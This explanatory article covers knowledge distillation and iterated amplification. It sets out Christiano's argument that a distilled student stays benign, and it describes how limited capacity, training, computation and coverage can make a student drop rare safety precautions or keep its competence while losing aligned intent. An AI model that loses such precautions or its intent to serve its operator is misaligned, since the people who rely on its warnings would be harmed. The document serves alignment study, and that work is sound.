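# What a Smaller Model Keeps and Loses When It Is Distilled from a More Capable System

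## Distillation, amplification and the claim that a weaker copy stays aligned

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another system, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a student that is faster and cheaper to run than the teacher. A model that serves many people has to answer quickly on limited hardware, and the model that learned a task best is often too slow for that.

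AI safety researchers have proposed a more ambitious use of distillation. In iterated amplification, the teacher is a person (or a model standing in for the person) who gets help from many copies of an earlier model. The student has to learn both what this team can do and what it is trying to do. Because the student is weaker than the team, it cannot learn everything, and what it fails to learn matters a great deal.

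### How a student learns from a teacher

The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) attributes the term "knowledge distillation" to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who set out the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already transferred the knowledge of a large ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions, into a single small model.

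To distill a model, engineers collect a set of inputs, called the transfer set, run the teacher on each one and store its outputs. They then adjust the student until its outputs on the same inputs are close to the stored ones. The inputs need no human labels, since the teacher provides the answers.

Engineers usually store more than the teacher's top answer. Hinton and colleagues used soft targets, the full list of probabilities that the teacher assigns to the possible answers. In their example, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still many times the probability it gives "carrot". That ratio carries information about how the teacher generalises, which the label "BMW" alone does not.

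To train the student, engineers need a number for how far its probabilities lie from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives answer *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the student gives it *q*ᵢ, the divergence on that input is

KL = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ),

in bits. Take a spam filter with two possible answers, and an email to which the teacher gives 0.9 for spam and 0.1 for not spam. A student that outputs the same pair has a divergence of zero. For a student that outputs 0.7 and 0.3, the sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3), or 0.326 − 0.158 = 0.168 bits. A student that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 does worse, at 0.208 bits, although its numbers are closer to the teacher's. It has nearly ruled out something that the teacher considers a one-in-ten possibility, and KL divergence punishes that heavily. With a flat zero in place of the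 0.01, the divergence would be infinite.

The imitation loss is the average of this mismatch over the transfer set. Hinton and colleagues minimised cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's own probabilities (0.469 bits in the spam example). The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising one quantity also minimises the other.

Very small probabilities cause trouble here. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. A student that swaps those two figures has missed something real about the shape of that 2, yet the mistake adds only about 0.00001 bits to its divergence. Their remedy is a setting called temperature. A classifier computes a raw score *z*ᵢ for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities with

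*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where the temperature *T* is normally 1. A higher *T* flattens the distribution. At *T* = 20, and with only those three digits in play, the teacher's probabilities become roughly 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19, and the same swap costs about 0.04 bits, some four thousand times as much. Teacher and student both use the high temperature during training; afterwards the student goes back to *T* = 1.

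The method worked well on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had no other protection against overfitting. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The resulting student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it recognised most threes without having trained on any. After they corrected a single number, a bias that made the network too unlikely to answer "3", it missed only 14 threes. Presumably the soft targets for the other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like.

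These are impressive copies, but they are not exact ones. A small model, Hinton and colleagues remark, typically cannot match the soft targets exactly.

### Iterated amplification

The digit experiments started with a good teacher. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks for which no good teacher is available, such as managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can demonstrate the right behaviour or judge it reliably. It proposes building the teacher partly from the student.

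*H* is the human expert, *X* is the assistant model, and Amplify^H(*X*) is the amplified system, in which *H* works with several copies of *X*. Suppose the question is what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. Without reading the whole document, *H* can ask one copy of *X* what the main components are, ask other copies how each component might fail, and write an answer from the replies. *X* then trains on many such pairs of question and final answer until it can produce the answer directly, without a person or sub-questions. *H* then works with copies of the improved *X*, and the cycle repeats.

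At first *X* answers at random, so *H* is in effect working alone. *X* begins by learning the simple answers that *H* can give unaided. *H* can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into parts that *X* can handle, and *X* learns those answers too. Throughout, the amplified system stays modestly better than *X* alone, and *X* "chases this moving target". Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which sub-questions *H* would ask and how *H* would combine the replies. This model generates most of the training data, which saves the expert's time.

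Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model *X* learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of the human, and they say the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks in this way.

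In this scheme, the student *X* is trained on final answers. It does not have to retrace the steps that led to them, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't and that it may instead find shortcuts that treat the question as a whole. Nobody writes down a goal for *X*. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how *H* combines the replies, which takes value judgements as well as facts, so *X* has to learn both the goal and the skill from the same examples.

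### Why the student has to be cheaper

Without distillation, the number of calls needed to answer a question would grow exponentially with the number of levels. Suppose *H* makes 1,000 calls to an assistant for each question, each assistant is itself a person who makes 1,000 calls to assistants, and so on for three levels. One answer then takes a billion calls at the bottom level. Distillation replaces the whole structure with a model that answers in one call, so the next round can start from that model.

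Training can use a teacher that is expensive to run because it calls the teacher only occasionally, and the student runs without the teacher once training is over. Paul Christiano gave an example in March 2017. If training calls the teacher once for every 10,000 runs of the student, and each call costs 1,000 times as much as a run, the teacher adds 10% to the cost of training.

But a single quick run of the student now has to replace an hour of a person's thought and a thousand consultations. The student can learn shortcuts for some of that work, but it has to guess at the rest and will often do worse there than the team it imitates.

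### The size of the gap in AlphaGo Zero

The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how large the difference can be. DeepMind (2017), which built it, said that it "becomes its own teacher". In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) pointed out that the program's training alternates between amplification and distillation.

A neural network looks at a board position and outputs a probability for every move, along with an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then runs the network repeatedly, following promising lines of play and counting how often it visits each move. The counts yield a second set of move probabilities, usually much better than the network's own. The network trains to match them, using a cross-entropy loss, and the next round of search uses the improved network. The network with search is therefore the teacher and the network alone is the student,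 and search does the job that the person does in iterated amplification.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports Elo ratings for AlphaGo Zero with search and for its raw network alone. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero with search reached 5,185, while the raw network, which played its most probable move, reached 3,055. A 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, or odds of three to one, and every further 200 points multiplies the odds by about three. Extrapolated to the 2,130-point gap, the odds are more than 100,000 to one. The raw network was still strong, rated just below AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which beat the European champion in 2015. Its teacher, the version with search, was rated far above AlphaGo Lee (3,739), which beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

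The figure probably overstates what distillation lost. Search had 5 seconds per move in the tournament but only about 0.4 seconds during training, so the network was compared with a stronger teacher than the one it learned from. The rules of Go also determine who won each game, and the network trains on that result as well as on the search's moves. Iterated amplification has no equivalent result to train on.

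### Intent, competence and Christiano's claim

An Elo rating measures only how well a player plays. When a system acts on somebody's behalf, its intent matters too. Intent is what the system is trying to do, and competence is how well it does it. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to book the cheapest train that arrives before a meeting. An assistant who misreads the timetable and books a train that gets in late has good intent but lacks competence. One who reads the timetable correctly but books a more expensive ticket because the agency pays a commission is competent but has the wrong intent.

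Christiano uses "aligned" in a narrow sense, to mean that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. An aligned AI can still make mistakes, including about what the operator wants. He concedes that the definition is imprecise. It is unclear how to apply words like "trying" to a neural network, and asking whether a system is aligned may not mean much if it is too weak to recognise or communicate with its operator.

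In March 2017, Christiano described training a weaker and faster student by using a "benign" teacher's judgements as the reward. "Benign" is his informal word for, roughly, having no aims at odds with those of the people the system serves. He claimed that if the training process is robust, the student will remain benign even on kinds of input that its training did not cover, though it may be incompetent there. In discussing a related scheme, he required benign behaviour on every input, everyday or not. The claim depends on robust training, but he had no finished method for achieving it and called it the largest technical uncertainty in the whole plan.

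Christiano claimed less about ability. The student's capabilities should be roughly the "intersection" of what the teacher can do and what the learning algorithm can learn. For example, an amplified system might be able to summarise a contract and also find two clauses, 200 pages apart, that contradict each other. If the algorithm can learn to summarise but cannot learn to find such contradictions in a single run, the student will only summarise. Similarly, if the teacher can't play chess, the student won't either, even if the algorithm could have learned it. On this view, two systems may each do things that the other cannot, so ability is not a single scale with the student slightly below the teacher.

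The claim that a weaker copy stays aligned is one step in an argument by induction. The argument is that the person at the start is benign, distillation yields a benign student, and a person with many benign assistants makes a benign team. These steps then repeat, with each round more capable than the last. Christiano had not formalised the argument, and he warned that a small probability of failure might grow from round to round. He put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning agents at "perhaps as high as 50%".

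It is still unclear what a student loses first when it lacks the capacity to retain everything its teacher can do. It might lose obscure knowledge, long chains of reasoning, or the caution that the teacher shows once in ten thousand cases. The claim that a weaker copy stays aligned also depends on the student losing competence before good intent, but a student could in principle stay capable while losing that intent. Engineers have an average imitation loss over a transfer set, but they need to know what a low average guarantees about a rare input on which one bad answer does serious harm.

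## Four different reasons a student falls short of its teacher

Engineers often use "limited capacity" to explain why a student does worse than its teacher, but the phrase covers at least four problems that need different fixes. Suppose the teacher is a team that checks prescriptions and warns the doctor whenever a patient's weak kidneys make an ordinary dose dangerous. The student approves a dangerous dose of this kind without a warning.

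| Shortfall | Definition | In this example | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | The student cannot hold the information | It has no room for the fact that this drug builds up in weak kidneys | A larger student |
| Computation per answer | The student cannot do in one pass what the teacher does in many steps | It holds the facts but cannot combine the dose, the blood test and the patient's weight in one go | More steps per answer |
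| Optimisation | The student could represent the teacher's behaviour, but training does not find it | A student of this size could do the whole check, but training settled on worse parameters | A different training run |
| Coverage | The transfer set never showed the behaviour | None of the training prescriptions was for a patient with weak kidneys | New inputs |

Different shortfalls are easy to confuse in practice, though an engineer can in principle find the cause by making one change at a time and checking which one brings the warning back.

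### Storage

A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To measure how much they can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on made-up biographies whose information content they could calculate. They found that a well-trained model stores about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. A student with a seventieth of its teacher's parameters would have room for about a seventieth as much knowledge, and rare facts are the most likely to be lost.

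A model that has reached its capacity should memorise no more, however much extra data it sees. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports this pattern in hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. As the datasets grew, the models memorised more, until the amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The two figures come from different kinds of data, so they need not agree.

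If storage is the problem, a larger student should do better. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), a model with 55 million parameters could memorise one million facts at 80% accuracy, and one with 160 million parameters could memorise seven million. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that factual recall also improves with size across 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase. But some model families consistently recall more than others of the same size, probably because of how their developers trained them.

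Even the levelling-off may not show that a model is full. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that earlier studies, including the one behind the 3.6-bit figure, used too little computing power and tried too few training settings for the models to reach their maximum on large datasets. It also claims that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a modest increase in width would make room for many more. If so, some apparent storage limits are due to inadequate training.

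### Computation per answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers. When the model writes out intermediate steps, it gets many more passes before it answers, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones. A student that must answer immediately doesn't get these extra passes.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tested how much of the slow work a model can learn to skip. Their teacher and student were both Llama-2-70B-chat, so they were the same size. The teacher used a slow method, such as rephrasing the question first or reasoning step by step. They ran the teacher several times on each question, kept only the answers that were consistent across runs, and discarded the intermediate text. They then trained the student to give those answers directly.

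| Task (score in %) | Direct answer, before training | Slow method | Direct answer, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion in the question | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Judging answers (agreement with people) | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

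The judging student needed 4 tokens per verdict, compared with about 2,100 for the slow method. On the letter and coin tasks, the slow method mainly made the question clearer, and a student can permanently learn what a question means. Some of the gain on the letter task came from practice, since training the model on its own filtered direct answers raised its score to 69.5%.

Distillation failed entirely on the maths problems, where the student scored 7%. Only about 57% of the training answers were correct, but a student that had learned to reproduce them would still have scored far higher. The original model solved more than half of the problems when Yu and colleagues let it write out its steps. A computation shortfall should produce this pattern. AlphaGo Zero's network shows it too, since it plays far better when search lets it run many times per move.

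Still, a student that fails when it answers directly may not have reached the limit of what one pass can do. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes training the small model GPT-2 Medium to carry out a teacher's reasoning steps internally. The model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers without writing any steps rose from 2% to 96%. An auxiliary network added some computation, and the model ran at 73% of the speed of ordinary direct answering.

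*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to multiply multi-digit numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning failed because the model never learned to connect digits that are far apart. A model trained on written steps that were gradually removed did learn to multiply. So the network could do the computation, but ordinary training didn't teach it how.

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a student has learned to answer directly when it is taking more steps. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) examines students that learned from a teacher that reasons at length and were then tested with their own reasoning mode switched off. Their scores rose mainly because they had started to reason in the visible answer. Anyone who runs such a test has to check the length of the student's answers.

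### Optimisation

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the student the same architecture as its teacher to isolate failures of training. Both were ResNet-20s, small image classifiers, and the task was to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 categories. Because the architectures were the same, the student could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same parameters.

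After 300 passes through the training images, the student gave the same top answer as the teacher on only 78.95% of them, even though it had trained to match the teacher on those same images. After 5,000 passes, far more than engineers normally use, agreement was only 83.3%. Switching to another common training algorithm reduced agreement.

Stanton and colleagues then set the student's initial parameters to a mixture of the teacher's final parameters and random ones. Training got stuck at a poor solution when the teacher's share of the mixture was 25% or less, but at 37.5% the student reached nearly 100% agreement. The student's size and images were the same as before, so neither storage nor coverage could explain the earlier failure. Starting from the teacher's own initial parameters made no difference.

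Engineers can rarely repeat this experiment with a real student, because a smaller network cannot start from a larger one's parameters. They can instead try other settings, other random starting points or longer training. If one of these runs succeeds, the problem was optimisation. If they all fail, optimisation may still be the problem, because a run nobody has tried might succeed.

### Coverage

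More inputs should help a student that has seen too little of its teacher's behaviour, and on an easy task they do. Stanton and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on only 200 images and distilled it into an identical network. With enough extra images of handwritten characters in the transfer set, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, where the teacher was made of five networks, the best way of varying the images raised agreement only to 86%, from 84.5% with simple cropping and flipping. The added variety also made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the transfer set, so improving coverage can make an optimisation problem worse.

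A transfer set can also include the right inputs but lack examples of the behaviour, if that behaviour is suppressed in the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean. They then used "unlearning", further training that suppresses a chosen ability, to stop it from producing good Korean. The ability remained, and a little training on Korean text quickly brought it back.

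Next they distilled the suppressed model into a new network of the same size with random starting parameters. The student learned English. When Lee and colleagues later trained it on Korean, it learned much more slowly than the suppressed teacher had, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. They found a similar pattern after suppressing multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract. The student lacked Korean because its teacher's outputs had contained none. Lack of room cannot explain the gap, since the original model had held both languages in the same number of parameters.

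The result depends on where the student starts. In a related experiment, two students learned to imitate a model trained only on English. One started with the bilingual model's parameters and the other with random ones. Imitation loss fell close to zero for both, but the student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, so it had kept a hidden ability even though its outputs almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model.

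Lee and colleagues see this as a way to remove dangerous abilities. It could just as easily remove a precaution that the teacher takes only in situations missing from the transfer set. A student can sometimes learn about a category of input it never sees, though. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognize threes from the teacher's probabilities for other digits. The suppressed model's outputs apparently carried too little information about Korean for its student to learn the language in a similar way.

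### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

In most real cases, several shortfalls are probably at work together. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and varied the size and training of both teachers and students. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, after which the students got worse. The researchers fitted the student's loss *L*ₛ with a formula of the form

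*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *M* × (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ.

*L*ₜ is the teacher's loss, *N* the number of parameters in the student and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. The losses measure how badly each model predicts real text. *A*, *B*, α, β and γ are positive constants estimated from the results. The factor *M* grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, and eventually the second rises by more than the first falls.

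Busbridge and colleagues describe this as a gap in learning capacity, which includes both what the student can represent and how well training can find it. The gap therefore depends on more than size, and in the formula a larger student and more training both shrink the second term. They also found that, with enough data or computing power, ordinary training on real text does at least as well as distillation. Iterated amplification lacks that alternative on tasks for which nobody can supply the right answers.

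The same problem appears when small models learn from strong reasoning models, which write long solutions before they answer. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. Teachers from an unfamiliar model family also tended to do worse, so a mismatch in style may matter as well as size. However, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that when one teacher is much better than another at a task, its advantage usually outweighs the capacity gap.

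Researchers disagree about whether shorter solutions help students learn. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) notes earlier evidence that small models may learn better from short, simple reasoning. But *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. That teacher's student scored 56.88%, while the other teacher's student scored 58.96%. A small student may need more steps than its teacher to reach the same answer, but it may also lose track of a very long solution.

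In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions to maths problems. They made the teachers by blending reasoning models with models that answer briefly, so the solutions ranged from long to short. In 41 of 54 combinations of teacher and student, the student was worse at maths after training. Accuracy rose as the solutions got shorter, mostly because students more often finished before reaching the length limit. But even the briefest teachers made the students worse in six of nine cases, so the length of the solutions can't fully explain the decline.

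The students' small size may not be the only reason they fell short. Kim and colleagues trained only a small add-on to each student and left the original parameters fixed, because they wanted to study what the add-on had learned. They also used only about 1,000 to 2,300 problems, all of which every teacher in the blend could solve. Full training or a wider set of problems might have produced better students of the same size.

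### Accuracy can hide a poor copy

All of these diagnoses depend on measuring how closely a student imitates its teacher, and accuracy is a poor measure of that. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that in language models, a student's performance is only weakly related to how closely it agrees with its teacher.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) examines what students copy, using more than 4,000 models trained on images, sound and text. It compares ordinary students with models that had no teacher, and with a "random control" that replaced the teacher's output with a flat distribution, which gives every answer the same probability. The flat distribution contains no information about the teacher, but it discourages overconfidence. In many tests, that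 was enough to match or beat distillation. On photographs of house numbers, the random control reached 95.7% accuracy and the best distilled students 95.4%. Distillation did better in other tests, for example by 70.3% to 68.4% for a smaller student on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

When students did come to resemble their teachers, they copied mistakes disproportionately. In a small model trained on Shakespeare, distillation raised agreement with the teacher by up to 10 percentage points on inputs the teacher got wrong, and by just over 2 points on inputs it got right. Part of this difference may arise because models trained on the same data already tend to agree on the right answers, which leaves less room for agreement to rise.

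But students can inherit a particular error. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a teacher on text with every "the" changed to "tha". On normal test text, this teacher completed "th" as "tha" 454 times. The students that relied most heavily on it made this error 436 times on average, compared with about 106 times for models trained without a teacher.

Larger students may copy their teacher more faithfully, but they also inherited more of its errors. As a student's width increased from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, the extra agreement on correct answers grew about 2.4 times, while the extra agreement on mistakes grew more than 5 times.

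### Why the cause matters for safety

A company that blames the missing kidney warning on limited capacity will probably pay for a larger student. The extra storage helps only if the student was short of storage. Larger models also usually have more layers, so they can do somewhat more computation in a single pass, but an amplified system may have spent thousands of steps on its answer. Training can settle on poor parameters in a large network too. If the transfer set contains nothing about weak kidneys, a student of any size may fail to learn the warning.

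Any of the four could therefore cause a safety failure, so a student with enough capacity for its teacher's caution may still not learn it. Christiano's claim that the student of a benign teacher stays benign depends on robust training, and shortfalls in optimisation or coverage can make training less robust. It makes sense to try the easiest checks first. Letting the student write out its steps may need no new training, and adding a few hundred patients with weak kidneys to the transfer set takes much less work than building a larger model.

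## How limited capacity is divided, and why rare features are dropped

A larger student can hold more of its teacher's knowledge, but it still has to leave some out if that knowledge exceeds its capacity. What it leaves out depends on how much each piece of knowledge lowers the average loss and how much capacity that piece takes up. The harm that omitting a piece could cause has no effect unless engineers build that harm into the loss.

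### Loss saved per bit

Suppose the student can store *M* bits and the teacher's behaviour is a long list of separate features, such as a fact, a habit of style or a rule about when to warn. Feature *i* comes up on a fraction *f*ᵢ of the inputs. Storing it takes *c*ᵢ bits and lowers the imitation loss on each of those inputs by *s*ᵢ. This lowers the average loss by *f*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ, which is the feature's loss weight. The student minimizes its average loss by storing the set of features with the largest total loss weight that fits into *M* bits.

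Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a traveller who wants to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable goods. If the goods can be divided, like flour or salt, the traveller should start with whatever is worth most per litre and carry on down the list until the bag is full. To see why, suppose a student stores a feature that saves 2 units of loss per bit and lacks one that saves 3. Moving one bit from the first feature to the second would lower the loss by 1 unit, so the student's loss was not yet as low as it could be. At the lowest loss no such swap remains, which means that every stored feature saves at least as much per bit as every missing one. There is then a cut-off λ, and the student keeps feature *i* only if

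(*f*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ) / *c*ᵢ > λ.

Real features don't divide this neatly, and a big one may not fit into the last gap, but this matters little when there are millions of small features. The cut-off is the saving per bit of the last feature that fits, rather than a value engineers choose, so it is lower in a larger student. Training reduces the loss without the student calculating any of this, and the rule describes where a perfectly trained student would end up.

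This example uses a cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats saved per bit of storage. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.

| Feature | Frequency | Loss saved each time | Storage | Loss saved per bit | Above the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting habit | 0.2 | 0.5 nats | 1,000 bits | 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Rare safety rule | 10⁻⁶ | 10 nats | 1,000 bits | 10⁻⁸ | No |
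| The same safety rule, reusing a feature already learned | 10⁻⁶ | 10 nats | 10 bits | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |

The 10-nat saving from the safety rule makes the teacher's answer about 22,000 times as probable, compared with 1.65 times for the formatting habit. But the formatting habit comes up 200,000 times as often, so the student keeps it and drops the safety rule.

The formula does not account for the fact that a fatal dose does more harm than an untidy list. Ordinary distillation gives every input the same weight. The safety rule falls short of the cut-off by a factor of 50, so the student would keep it if engineers gave errors on it more than 50 times the usual weight.

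The last row shows how much the size of a new rule depends on the features the student already has. If the student can already detect weak kidneys, because that helps with thousands of ordinary prescriptions, the rule only has to connect that feature to a warning. It might then need 10 bits, and the student would keep it even though it is needed as rarely as before.

### Rare facts in a mixture of text

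Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, applied the knapsack argument to language models and tested it. They invented biographies, giving each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. The mixing ratio is the biographies' share of the training text.

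The rule is simpler for random facts. A birth month chosen at random takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, to store, and storing it lowers the model's loss by the same 3.6 bits each time it appears in the text. The two amounts cancel, so a fact's value per bit of storage is its frequency.

Gu and colleagues proved two theorems about an ideal learner, one that reaches the lowest loss possible for its capacity. If the training text contains only equally frequent facts, each bit of capacity lowers the loss by the same amount until the learner has stored them all, so its knowledge grows steadily with size. The second theorem covers facts mixed with web text that shares no information with them. The first bits used for web text lower the loss a lot because they capture common words and basic grammar, but each further bit helps less. Below a certain size, the learner uses all its capacity for web text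 and learns none of the facts. Once it is past that size and has enough extra capacity for all the facts, it learns every one, so its knowledge of them jumps suddenly instead of growing steadily.

The position of the jump follows from how the loss on web text falls with capacity. In many experiments it follows a power law, *C* + *A*/*M*^α, where *C*, *A* and α are constants. The value of one more bit is the slope of that curve, α*A*/*M*^(α+1). A fact is worth storing once its frequency exceeds this value, so the threshold frequency is proportional to

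1/*M*^(α+1).

To check the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with different frequencies, which together made up 1% of the text. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. They also measured how loss on the web text fell as models grew and found α ≈ 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The observed exponent was 1.152. With either exponent, the required frequency rises faster than the model shrinks. For a model ten times smaller to learn a fact, the fact must appear about 19 times as often (10^1.283) by the predicted exponent, or about 14 times as often by the observed one.

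Existing models show a similar pattern. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on 14,000 factual questions, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each topic appears in training text. Larger models could generally answer questions about less popular topics reliably. The minimum popularity needed for reliable answers fell with model size, roughly following a power law. The exponent varied between families, which differ in architecture and training data.

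### More training and less data

Longer training does not always make up for a low mixing ratio. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture in which 20% of the text came from 320,000 biographies. After 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times, the model's accuracy was still close to zero. Models of the same size learned most of the biographies when the mixing ratio was high enough, so the model had enough capacity to learn them. At 20%, the web text was a better use of that capacity. Longer training also adds exposures to web text, so each fact's share of the training inputs stays the same.

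Removing some of the biographies from the training text improved accuracy. In models with 410 million parameters, accuracy on 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero even when they made up 30% of the text. When Gu and colleagues kept a random quarter of the biographies, accuracy rose to 23.5%. It reached 37.5% with half of them and 39.8% with 56%, but fell back to near zero with 62.5%. When a smaller set fills the same share of the text, each person appears more often, which lifts every remaining fact over the threshold, but with 62.5% of the biographies each one was still too rare.

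With real Wikipedia biographies, adding short restatements of the main facts had a similar effect. Roughly tripling each fact's frequency this way increased the number of facts learned twentyfold.

Because the threshold is so sharp, engineers who shrink a student step by step might see its recall of a group of facts barely change and then suddenly collapse. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that real data should blur the effect, because Wikipedia mixes simple facts with scientific theories that are harder to learn. Each fact or procedure can still have its own threshold.

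### Partial storage in toy networks

A neural network can also store a feature badly, rather than fully or not at all. A layer with *D* neurons produces *D* numbers, and researchers often picture each feature as a direction in *D*-dimensional space. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, the directions can't all be at right angles, and features whose directions overlap interfere with each other.

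Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a small network should divide its dimensions. They measure capacity in fractions of a dimension, not in bits. If **w**ᵢ is the direction (and length) that the network gives to feature *i*, the feature's capacity is

*C*ᵢ = (**w**ᵢ·**w**ᵢ)² / Σⱼ(**w**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ)².

The numerator measures the feature's own strength, and the sum adds the interference from all the others. A feature at right angles to every other feature has a capacity of 1. Three features of equal length, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, each have a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, for a total of 2, which is the number of dimensions in the plane.

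At the lowest loss, there is again a common cut-off for how much a little more capacity must reduce the loss. Features that would still be above the cut-off with a whole dimension get the whole dimension, and features that are below it even with no capacity get nothing. Every other feature gets just enough capacity that the next little bit would reduce the loss by exactly the cut-off amount.

In the network that Scherlis and colleagues solved, the width of this middle band depends on the inputs' kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually absent but occasionally strong. If the kurtosis is 9, features with an importance above a cut-off λ get a full dimension, those below λ/4 get none, and those in between share dimensions. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, there is no middle band, and every feature gets either a full dimension or none. Rare features can share more easily because they seldom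 occur together, so interference between them does less damage.

A student might therefore learn a safety rule near the cut-off only imprecisely. It could give the kidney warning too weakly, or for the wrong patient because an overlapping feature had partly triggered it. An evaluator who saw one correct warning could easily conclude that the student had learned the whole rule.

Later work is consistent with this picture but does not prove it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that the most important features in a toy model lie almost at right angles, while less important ones overlap more. It predicts that under strong superposition, loss should often be inversely proportional to the network's width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives a fitted exponent of 0.91 for open-weight language models, close to the predicted 1. The review warns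 that this match doesn't show that interference drives the loss throughout a network.

*Predictable Confabulations* uses superposition to explain why small models recall mainly well-known topics. It proposes that interference creates noise that increases as a model shrinks, and that rare concepts are the first to be lost in it. Its fitted curve implies that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on one low-frequency topic. But the paper compares models trained by others, so it can't isolate the effect of a topic's frequency in their training data.

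### Skills and the order of learning

A student needs skills as well as facts. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats everything a network learns as separate units called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. If every quantum takes up the same capacity and reduces loss by the same amount each time it is used, a network should learn the most frequently used quanta first.

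They assume that the *k*th most used quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1). If each quantum takes *C* parameters, a network with *N* parameters has room for *N*/*C* of them, and the rarest one it keeps has a frequency proportional to 1/*N*^(α+1). Gu and colleagues derived the same relationship for facts, but they started from the loss on web text and made no assumption about separate skills.

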